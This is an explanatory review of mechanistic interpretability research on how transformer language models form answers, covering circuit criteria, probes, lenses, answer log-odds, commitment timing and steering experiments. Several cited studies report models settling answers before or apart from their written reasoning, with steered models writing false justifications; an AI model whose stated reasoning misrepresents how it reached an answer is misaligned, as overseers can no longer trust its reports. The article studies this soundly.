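# Identifying complete causal circuits for decision formation in transformer language models

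## What is a decision inside a language model, and what would its circuit be?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything that comes before it. When it is asked a question with a fixed set of possible answers and gives one of them, something in its internal computation must account for that outcome. A circuit is a proposed explanation in terms of a small subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that together produce the behaviour. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this task to working back from a compiled program to readable source code. They hoped that reverse engineering language models would help explain their known safety problems and anticipate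 new ones.

### From tokens to an answer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks). Qwen3-4B, an openly downloadable model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A transformer first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the input. In Qwen3-4B, each embedding has 2,560 numbers (*Positions Are Not Facts*, 2026).

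The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token position. Every later component reads its input from the stream and adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and all the outputs so far, with no processing of its own. A component in layer 30 can therefore directly use what a component in layer 2 added, unless a layer in between has deleted it.

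Two kinds of component add to the stream: attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a vector from each, and adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the stream at the current position. The heads within a layer work in parallel and independently. The MLP layers process each position separately, passing its vector through a large bank of simple nonlinear units and adding the output back to the stream.

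After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then picks a token, in the simplest case the most probable one, and appends it to the text. To get the next token, it runs the model again on the extended text. Each run of the model is called a forward pass.

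Some newer models have a different design. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-27B, in which 48 of the 64 layers use linear attention. These layers keep a running summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at each token separately. The account of attention heads above applies only to the other 16 layers. Most published circuits come from models with the older design.

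### The forward pass as a graph

Circuit research treats the forward pass as a graph. In the usual version, given in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output is part of the second's input. Because components add their outputs to a shared sum that later components take as input, each component has an edge from every earlier component.

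Such a graph has many edges. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of the early work, has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers (*MechRL*, 2026). With the embedding and the final logits as end points, and one edge for each connected pair, its graph has about 11,600 edges. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads and 36 MLP layers, and the same count gives roughly 690,000. A finer graph would also separate the token positions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) does this, treating the same head at two positions as two nodes.

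### A decision as a choice between answers

"Decision" suggests deliberation, but circuit research can do with something much thinner: the selection of one answer from a finite set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, make this exact. They fix the possible answers, say "yes" and "no", list the wordings that count as each, and compute the probability that the model gives to continuing with one or the other. For two answers a single number then carries everything, the answer log-odds:

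δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

At δ = 0 the model favours neither answer. At δ = 2, "yes" has about 88% of the two answers' combined probability. Zhang and colleagues call δ a projection of the model's probabilities onto chosen wordings. It does not measure what the model believes in any wider sense, and different wordings can give different values.

Most circuit experiments use a quantity closely related to δ, the logit difference, which is the score of one answer token minus the score of its rival. The two quantities are equal when each answer is a single token and the answer comes next, because softmax divides by the same total for both tokens and that total cancels. δ applies more widely because it can also be computed for longer answer phrases and at points well before the answer.

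The logit difference measures the model's choice between two candidate words, but not whether it would write something else. In the best-known example, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Yet the right name had an average probability of only 49%, so much of the rest must have gone to words that were neither name.

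### A running example

Zhang and colleagues built their main test around a small sum. The prompt gives four numbers, asks whether a+b+c+d is even, and requires a response of exactly five lines. With the numbers 3, 5, 4 and 7, a correct response is:

```
s1 = 3 + 5 = 8
s2 = 4 + 7 = 11
total = 8 + 11 = 19
parity = odd
Verdict: no
```

Changing the 7 to a 6 makes the total 18 and the answer "yes". Most causal experiments on circuits use a clean and corrupted pair like this one, meaning two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers.

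The model could solve this simple task in several ways. It could add the numbers and check whether the last digit of the total is even. It could ignore their sizes and count how many are odd, since three odd numbers and an even one always make an odd sum. Or, when it reaches the last line, it could skip the arithmetic and turn the "odd" already written on the line above into "no". All these routes give the same answer whenever the written lines are correct, so we can't tell from correct answers which one the model used.

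### Three claims about the same verdict

Suppose a researcher examines Qwen3-4B partway through this response. The weakest thing they might establish is that the answer is already readable, meaning that some method can recover "no" from the model's internal state before "no" appears. Information can be readable even where the model has computed nothing. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell even numbers from odd ones using only the embeddings of the number tokens. The classifiers were almost perfect on models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. An embedding is looked up before any layer runs, so once "19" is in the text, "odd" is probably readable from its embedding, whether or not the model uses that fact for its verdict.

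A stronger claim is that a particular component affects the answer. Supporting it requires changing the component and watching the output, rather than only reading its activations. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) offers an example close to the parity task. In the model it examined, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers when the prompt asked for the sum of 15 and 93. Removing number-related signals like this from the model showed that its additions depended on them. Still, this test is easy to pass. A head that only tracks which line of the template comes next might well pass it, because disturbing that head would disturb the verdict too.

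The third claim is that these components together compute the answer in this way. Supporting it requires identifying the parts and what passes between them, and ruling out other routes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often write as if they had established such a claim when their evidence supports only one of the weaker claims. The paper's example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations (the values its components take on a given input), refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it, since an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows an effect only under the conditions tested, and does not establish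 that the altered layer is the refusal mechanism.

The main result of Zhang and colleagues belongs with the first claim. They measured when the model's preference for its eventual answer stabilises, and explicitly did not claim to "identify a complete causal circuit for decision formation". We can know when an answer is settled without knowing what settled it, and circuit research tries to find that cause.

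### What makes a subgraph a good circuit

The benchmark paper *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computational graph. Any subgraph fits this definition. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests to separate good candidates from bad ones: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. All three rely on patching, which switches off parts of the model by overwriting their activations with either averages over many prompts or values from a corrupted prompt.

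Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is overwritten. Wang and colleagues took a plain difference: their circuit for the Mary-and-John task came within 0.46 of the model's full logit difference of 3.56, so it kept 87% of it. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio, which they take from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

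faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit difference, m(circuit) is its value with everything outside the circuit patched, m(nothing) is its value with every component patched, and m(model) is its value in the intact model.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose m is the score for "no" minus the score for "yes" on the parity prompt with total 19. In the intact model, m is 4. With everything patched from the prompt whose total is 18, the model leans towards "yes" and m is −2. With only the parts outside the circuit patched, m is 3.4. Faithfulness is then (3.4 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 5.4 / 6 = 0.9. A circuit that left the model undecided, with m at 0, would still score 2/6, or about 0.33, because the baseline is −2 and moving from there to 0 recovers a third of the difference between the baseline and the intact model.

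The ratio usually falls between 0 and 1, as *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) observes, but it can fall outside that range. Because some components work against the right answer, a circuit that leaves them out could reach 4.6 in the example and score 1.1, outperforming the model it is meant to explain. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used the same word both for finding the parts that help performance and for finding every part that helps or hurts it. The second aim is the relevant one for explaining how the model reaches its decision. *MechRL* avoids the restriction to two answers by comparing the circuit's probabilities with the model's over the whole vocabulary.

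A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still miss half of the mechanism. Imagine that the model both checks the last digit of the total and counts the odd numbers, and that either route is enough to produce the full logit difference of 4. A circuit with only the first route would pass the faithfulness test, at least when the patching uses averages that carry no information about the particular numbers. Completeness is the requirement that the circuit contain every component that contributes, including backups like the second route. Wang and colleagues defined it through knockouts. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit, and C∖K for the circuit with a set of nodes K switched off. The circuit is complete if

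|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every subset K of C. The circuit and the model must behave alike, and must go on behaving alike when the same parts of both are damaged. In the example, let K be the whole first route. The circuit is then empty and scores 0, while the model carries on with the second route and scores 4. The gap of 4 exposes the omission.

Wang and colleagues could not test every subset, because their circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested a sample. Later work often substitutes a test that takes less compute. Marks and colleagues remove the circuit and measure the faithfulness of what is left, which should be near 0. This test would also catch the missing second route, but it could wrongly pass a circuit made up of a single indispensable head. Chen and colleagues show that when several components are jointly necessary, a circuit needs to contain only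 one of them to pass, because removing that one is enough to break the behaviour.

The whole model is trivially faithful and complete, and explains nothing. Minimality guards against this by asking whether every component in the circuit is needed there. Switching components off one at a time will not settle it: with both parity routes in the circuit, removing any single part of one changes nothing, because the other covers for it. Wang and colleagues therefore ask, for each node v, whether there is some set K of other nodes in the circuit such that removing v makes a large difference once K is already gone:

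|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

When K is the whole counting route, each necessary part of the last-digit route now shows its effect. Every head in the Mary-and-John circuit passed the test, though for some the difference was as little as 1% of the model's original logit difference.

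## When does a model's answer become readable?

A readout is any method that extracts the model's current answer from its internal state or output probabilities without showing how the answer arose. Researchers mainly use trained probes, lenses that turn an intermediate layer into words, and direct scoring of the possible answers. The same answer can become readable at different points depending on the method, partly because the methods measure different things.

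### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for the parity task, a researcher would run the model on many sums, save the residual stream at one layer and position, label each saved vector with the model's yes-or-no answer, and train the classifier on the labeled vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and predicts "yes" if the result is above a threshold.

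In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the last token before a model begins its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Jo reports in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) that these probes predicted the eventual answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A linear probe that must work at any point in a long response does much worse. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that such probes perform close to chance at every layer, probably because no single token reliably carries the answer. They instead used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and pools them before predicting the answer.

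### Lenses

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the matrix that normally converts the last layer's stream into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer's stream, which gives the words the model would favour if processing stopped there. According to *PatchLens* (2026), early layers often give unrelated words and later ones converge on the output. A word that ranks high at layer 10 may still be overwritten.

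This only works if the layers all represent information in the same coordinates, and often they don't. On the model GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports. The tuned lens, which that paper introduced, learns a correction for each layer ℓ:

scores = W_U (W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ and W_U is the model's own final matrix. Training sets W_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a correction trained to imitate the final output may skip intermediate steps. In the parity task, a tuned lens might give "no" at a layer where the model has computed only "odd".

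*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a newer method, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the stream at one layer would alter the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. The lens uses the resulting matrix in place of all the remaining layers. Its top words are those the model is disposed to write now or later, so they can include concepts the model never writes. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens gave "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. The readings are noisy in the first third of the layers, and the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

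### Scoring the possible answers

In forced answering, the researcher cuts off the response, appends a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The method is easy to apply, but it makes the model continue text it might never have written.

The answer log-odds δ of Zhang and colleagues instead scores whole answer phrases as continuations of the text so far. The score of a phrase y with tokens y₁ to y_T is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

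S(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁)

In the formula for δ, P(yes) is the sum of the probabilities of all the phrases that count as "yes", and P(no) is the corresponding sum for "no".

The phrases, such as "Verdict: no", come from the final line of the template. Halfway through the second line, both are very unlikely because the model is about to write a digit. Suppose "Verdict: yes" has a probability of 0.0001 there and "Verdict: no" has 0.0009. Then δ is log(1/9), about −2.2, and "Verdict: no" has 90% of their combined probability. So early in a response, δ can indicate a strong preference between two phrases that the model is almost certain not to write next.

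### When the preference settles

Zhang and colleagues define three quantities in addition to δ. Answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can extract the answer from the text. Commitment time is the first token before onset at which the preferred answer matches the final one, |δ| is at least 2, and the preference stays the same until onset. Lead is the number of tokens between commitment time and answer onset.

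For example, suppose the answer "no" appears at token 43. δ is +3 at token 12, crosses to −2.4 at token 30, weakens to −1.1 at token 34, and then falls to −9. Commitment time is token 30 because "no" stays ahead from then on, even when δ weakens at token 34, so the lead is 13 tokens. The strong "yes" at token 12 doesn't count because it reversed.

Stopping a model partway through its response and checking whether it still reaches the same answer cannot show when the answer was settled if decoding is greedy, meaning that the program always picks the most probable token. Restarted from any point in its own response, the model produces the same remaining tokens as before. The answer would therefore seem fixed from the first token, even if the model had no preference between "yes" and "no" at that stage.

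The main experiment used greedy decoding on Qwen3-4B, with 352 responses in four conditions: the parity task described earlier, a reworded version with different line labels, a version answered with "affirmative" or "negative", and a comparison task asking whether a+b is greater than c+d.

| Condition | Responses | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead in stricter rerun | Simple stopping rule correct |
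|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Parity, reworded | 96 | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Parity, other answer words | 96 | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Comparison | 64 | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

The preference settled before the answer appeared in every condition, but the median lead on parity was only 9 or 10 tokens, below the average. The last two lines of the template take up roughly that many tokens, so in a typical response the preference probably settled around when the model finished writing the total. In a rerun with more tightly controlled formats, the parity leads shrank to a few tokens, so the model may already have written "odd" when the preference settled, leaving only the step from "odd" to "no".

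δ tracks the answer the model is going to write, whether or not that answer is correct. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of those its preference for the wrong answer had settled an average of 18.6 tokens before it answered.

Commitment time is also known only in hindsight, since an observer partway through the response cannot tell whether the preference will change again. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that could run live, stopping once |δ| reaches 2 and the last three readings favour the same answer. On the parity tasks it picked the eventual answer about half the time, no better than chance. It also stopped almost at once, on average 42.9 tokens before an onset at token 43. So the model had a strong preference from the start of the response, but it was unrelated to the final answer. Some of the longest leads may therefore come from arbitrary early preferences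 that happened to match the final answer and never changed. In the stricter rerun, rules tuned on separate responses were correct 90% to 100% of the time, but they typically had to wait until around two thirds of the way through the response.

Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict δ from the stream at layer 21. Within each of the three parity conditions, the correlation between predicted and actual δ was between 0.93 and 0.96. A single probe trained on all three did about as well. But when they left the reworded prompt out of the training data, the correlation on that prompt fell to 0.44, and to 0.38 for a probe that read several layers. The stream still encoded δ on that prompt, but in a form the probe had not been trained on. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has no preference, and a successful one may depend on a format specific to its prompt.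 Although probes could read the preference, steering the activations shifted δ only slightly and did not change the final verdicts.

### Early on some questions, late on others

Results are more mixed when models reason for longer. Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large models that write long chains of thought, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. At each stage of the reasoning, they predicted the final answer with attention probes and with forced answering. They also had another language model read the text so far and name an answer only if the text had indicated one.

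On the easier questions, both readouts were accurate almost from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe assigned the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. When one question asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

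On the hard questions, the readouts and the text-reading model all began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text-reading model changed over the response, where 0 means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were closer to each other, at 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions the text-reading model's accuracy lagged behind the probe's.

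Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that the answer becomes readable much later on tasks that need many steps. Their readout, Tele-Lens, passes one token's activations through a small trained network and then through the model's final matrix. One of their 12 tasks asks whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. As Qwen3-32B worked through the digits, the readout gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.94 after the last. For a smaller model that they trained on the tasks, the probability rose from 0.51 to 0.97.

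Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions the models were asked. Without written reasoning, the models in Xu and colleagues' study did little better than chance on the digit task, so there was probably no correct answer for a readout to find at the start. A model can often recall a fact in a single forward pass, however, and Xu and colleagues also found early signals on commonsense and MMLU questions. These signals gave fewer correct answers than Qwen3-32B did when answering without reasoning. They interpret the early signal as a rough gist of the answer rather than the result of a reasoning path planned in advance.

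However, difficulty does not fully explain when an answer becomes readable. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning. For the rest, they forced an answer after each sentence of reasoning. The answer often settled in one abrupt step. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The step came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for gemma-4-26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, and its timing depended more on the model than on the set of questions.

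The readouts also differ in how many tokens they use. The attention probes of Boppana and colleagues use every token so far, while Tele-Lens uses only one and may miss an answer spread over several. That could delay its readings on some tasks, but is unlikely to on the digit task, where the models failed without written steps. Very late readings may only reflect which word comes next. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026), the accuracy of a readout of the final answer rose from chance 16 tokens before the answer to 86% one token before it.

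Finally, "readable" can mean that a model can give the right answer when asked now, or that it would keep giving that answer at every later point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separates the two. Scalena and colleagues found many responses in which the model reached one or more high-confidence answers and then dropped them. In these responses, a method that dates the decision to the first high-confidence answer would place it too early.

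### An agent choosing its moves

The same question arises when a model acts instead of answering. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. At many points in that reasoning, the researchers forced a choice between left, right, up and down, and recorded the probabilities. They counted the model as committed once its preferred move stopped changing.

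Over 1,276 decisions, the preferred move switched 6.0 times on average before commitment. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. Where the text also explicitly committed to a move, the forced choice had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was nearly the same at points before the text had mentioned any move as a decision.

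Okcu and colleagues call this process gradual, but Scalena and colleagues saw an abrupt step in the same model. An average over many decisions would look smooth even if each decision happened in a single jump, but six switches per decision are inconsistent with a single jump. Scalena and colleagues kept only responses in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, which may favour large steps.

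The model's answers about the grid rarely changed when its preferred move did. Okcu and colleagues asked it six factual questions about its situation at points along the way. Across 682 changes of preferred move, an answer switched between correct and incorrect only 14 times.

The gap in the paper's title measures how much worse the chosen move is than the best available one, given where probes place the agent and the values that its past choices imply. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, so the moves became more consistent with the decoded beliefs, even though the probes located the agent less precisely by then.

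### The choice of answers and wordings

All of these estimates of when the answer becomes readable depend on which output the researcher scores. In the stricter rerun, Zhang and colleagues scored the answer words alone as well as the full final line. The two versions of δ correlated at 0.99 or above, but on the reworded prompt they indicated different answers 11% of the time.

Jo found a larger effect with a reader, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Qwen3-8B had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, and it usually recommended walking. Jo took activations from the point where Qwen was already writing its recommendation. The reader got 2 of 16 cases right when asked an open question about what Qwen would answer, and 11 right from the same activations when asked whether Qwen would say walk or drive. The sample is small, and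 the closed question was biased toward "drive", which the reader answered 83% of the time on unrelated text.

As with the logit difference, the model may also rank something that isn't on the list above every listed answer. A readout can establish only which of the listed answers, in the listed wordings, the model came to rank above the others, and when.

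## Why does a readable answer not explain how it was reached?

Suppose a probe reads "no" from Qwen3-4B's internal state on the parity prompt, just after the model has written the total, 19. This would not explain the verdict, for at least four reasons. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with "no", such as the word "odd" that the model is about to write. The state may contain "no" without any later layer using it. An earlier part of the model may already have determined the verdict, so that the state only records it. Even if the state does cause the verdict, it may look the same whether the model added the numbers or counted the odd ones.

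### What else a probe could be reading

A probe has its own parameters, so it can learn to do a task itself instead of finding the result in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the model corresponds to these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

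On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network scored 97.3%. But the network also got 92.8% of the random labels right, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's tagging accuracy and its random-label accuracy, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the network. This makes the network's high accuracy much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

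*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using a control task as that baseline. A control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. A probe that only memorises each word's label does best on such a task, so the task is a poor match for the real one.

A state's position in the chain of thought can also inflate a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a state from the chain into another run will recover the answer. Copying works more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of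 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so their predictions depended on more than position.

### The next word or the final answer

A probe can pass these controls and still detect the name the model is about to write instead of its final answer. A model often names several candidates in its written reasoning before choosing one, and just before it writes a name, its internal state must contain the information needed to write that name. Han and colleagues tested whether answer probes detect the upcoming name instead of the final answer.

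They used DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, which Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the time by writing out its reasoning. They took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the model's states at this token, one to predict the candidate named next and one to predict the final answer.

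Over 353 puzzles, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two probes were right 86.7% and 24.0% of the time, respectively.

The final-answer probe might have been too weak to detect the answer. To check, Han and colleagues added the embedding of the right candidate to each state and retrained the probe. The probe found the answer 97.5% of the time when the embedding was added at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth. A signal of this form would have to be very faint for the probe to miss it, though the model could encode its answer in some other form.

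The result did not carry over to Qwen3-8B answering MMLU questions in thinking mode. Han and colleagues used an attention probe over all the tokens so far, as Boppana and colleagues did, at points where the next option letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer. Over 467 questions, the final-answer probe at layer 22 beat a fixed guess by 62.8 percentage points, while the next-letter probe beat it by only 23.0. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't just computing the correct answer itself.

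The dominant signal therefore depends on the setting. Han and colleagues cannot say why, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed at once. They tried to run both models on both tasks, but the next-candidate probes did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. In an exploratory run on MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, so the model alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

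Han and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information that the probes read. They first tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. As a check, they pushed the state towards a different candidate right where the model writes its answer, but none of 400 answers changed. They drew no conclusion from steering, because if it has no effect there, a lack of effect elsewhere doesn't show that the model ignores the information.

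An exploratory test on Qwen3.5-4B worked better. Just before the model named one candidate, Han and colleagues replaced its layer-20 state with the state from just before it named another candidate in the same response. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. The 70% is not very surprising, since the state just before a name largely has to determine that name. The lack of effect on the final answer is more interesting, though the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

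### Information the model does not use

A probe is trained separately from the model, so it may pick up directions that the model's later layers don't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing a property from the internal representations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measuring how BERT's word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much word prediction depended on it.

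A probe can read a variable from a model's activations before the model can answer correctly. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined Pythia language models at different stages of training. By step 1,000, linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly at every model size, with an AUC of at least 0.99, but the largest model's answer scores started near chance, at 0.52. The probe was probably reading information from the prompt that this model had not yet learned to turn into an answer. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect compared with adding random directions in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage.

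Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with the answer log-odds δ. They pushed the layer-24 stream along a direction that a linear probe had learned for δ and recomputed δ. The strongest push moved δ by an average of 0.115 in the intended direction. The average |δ| beforehand was about 2.58, so this shift was less than 5% of the distance to the point where the preference flips. The preferred answer changed in 1.6% of states, and no final answer changed in a small test with full responses.

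They also tried an apparent shortcut to finding a circuit, ranking all the attention heads by how well their outputs predict δ and taking the best ones. Some heads predicted it very well, with correlations of up to 0.97 on the parity task. But steering the top heads along the probe's direction moved δ by only 0.026 on average, compared with 0.070 for random heads. The medians were almost equal, so the random heads were not clearly better, but the top heads had no advantage. Many heads seem to carry information about δ, and there is no particular reason to think a circuit made of the most readable ones is the mechanism.

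Part of the explanation may be geometric. When a model chooses between four answer words, three directions in its final state determine all the differences between their scores. A change at right angles to these directions doesn't affect those differences, no matter how much information a probe could extract from it.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, tested how much such outside information matters. They had five models name the emotion in a recording. The models were right 47.4% of the time on average, while a linear probe on the same state was right 75.2% of the time. The researchers then paired recordings in which one speaker said the same words with different emotions, and swapped parts of the state between them. Swapping the directions tied to the answer words changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3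 percentage points more often than swapping random directions. Swapping the most informative directions outside that space added at most 2.1 points.

However, a model may still use a direction even when changing its state along that direction fails to change its answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models questions whose text contradicts common knowledge, for instance by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. About 97% of the time, a probe recovered the answer that the text supports, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only about half the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the state along the relevant direction barely affected these answers. Yet on ordinary commonsense questions, removing that direction eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for pairs with opposite answers.

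When Ding and Zhang replaced the entire state with one from a matching commonsense question, they corrected 57% of the 42 answers the model had got wrong. But they did this at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the answer is nearly finished, so the swap may have mostly copied the other question's answer.

### When steering does change the answer

Steering along a probe's direction does sometimes work. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested it with probes that predict a model's answer before its reasoning starts. They subtracted the average activation preceding "no" answers from the average preceding "yes" answers, then added a multiple of the difference at every token the model then wrote. In every combination of five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models and four yes-or-no tasks, this flipped answers more often than steering along a random direction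 of the same length. The gap was widest in the larger models, where random directions had less effect.

Steering also changed the written reasoning. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer the steering favoured. In other cases, the model stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues take these cases as a sign that the answer can reach the output by a path that bypasses the written reasoning.

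However, Cox and colleagues steered every token, including those in which the model writes its answer. Some flips may therefore come from steering the answer word directly, which would also explain cases where the model states correct facts and then draws the wrong conclusion. They leave open whether they edited a commitment that existed before the reasoning. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

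Their results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who changed the model's internal state at only one position and used different tasks. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so these models mostly didn't need to write out their reasoning before answering. The probes were weakest on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.88.

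Even a direction that steers a model may contain a lot that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features, which are directions that a separately trained dictionary links to recognisable concepts. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

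In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) compared two features that are active when a model is asked the colour of grass. Both respond to the word "green" and raise the scores of green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature feeds into later features for numerical colour codes. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

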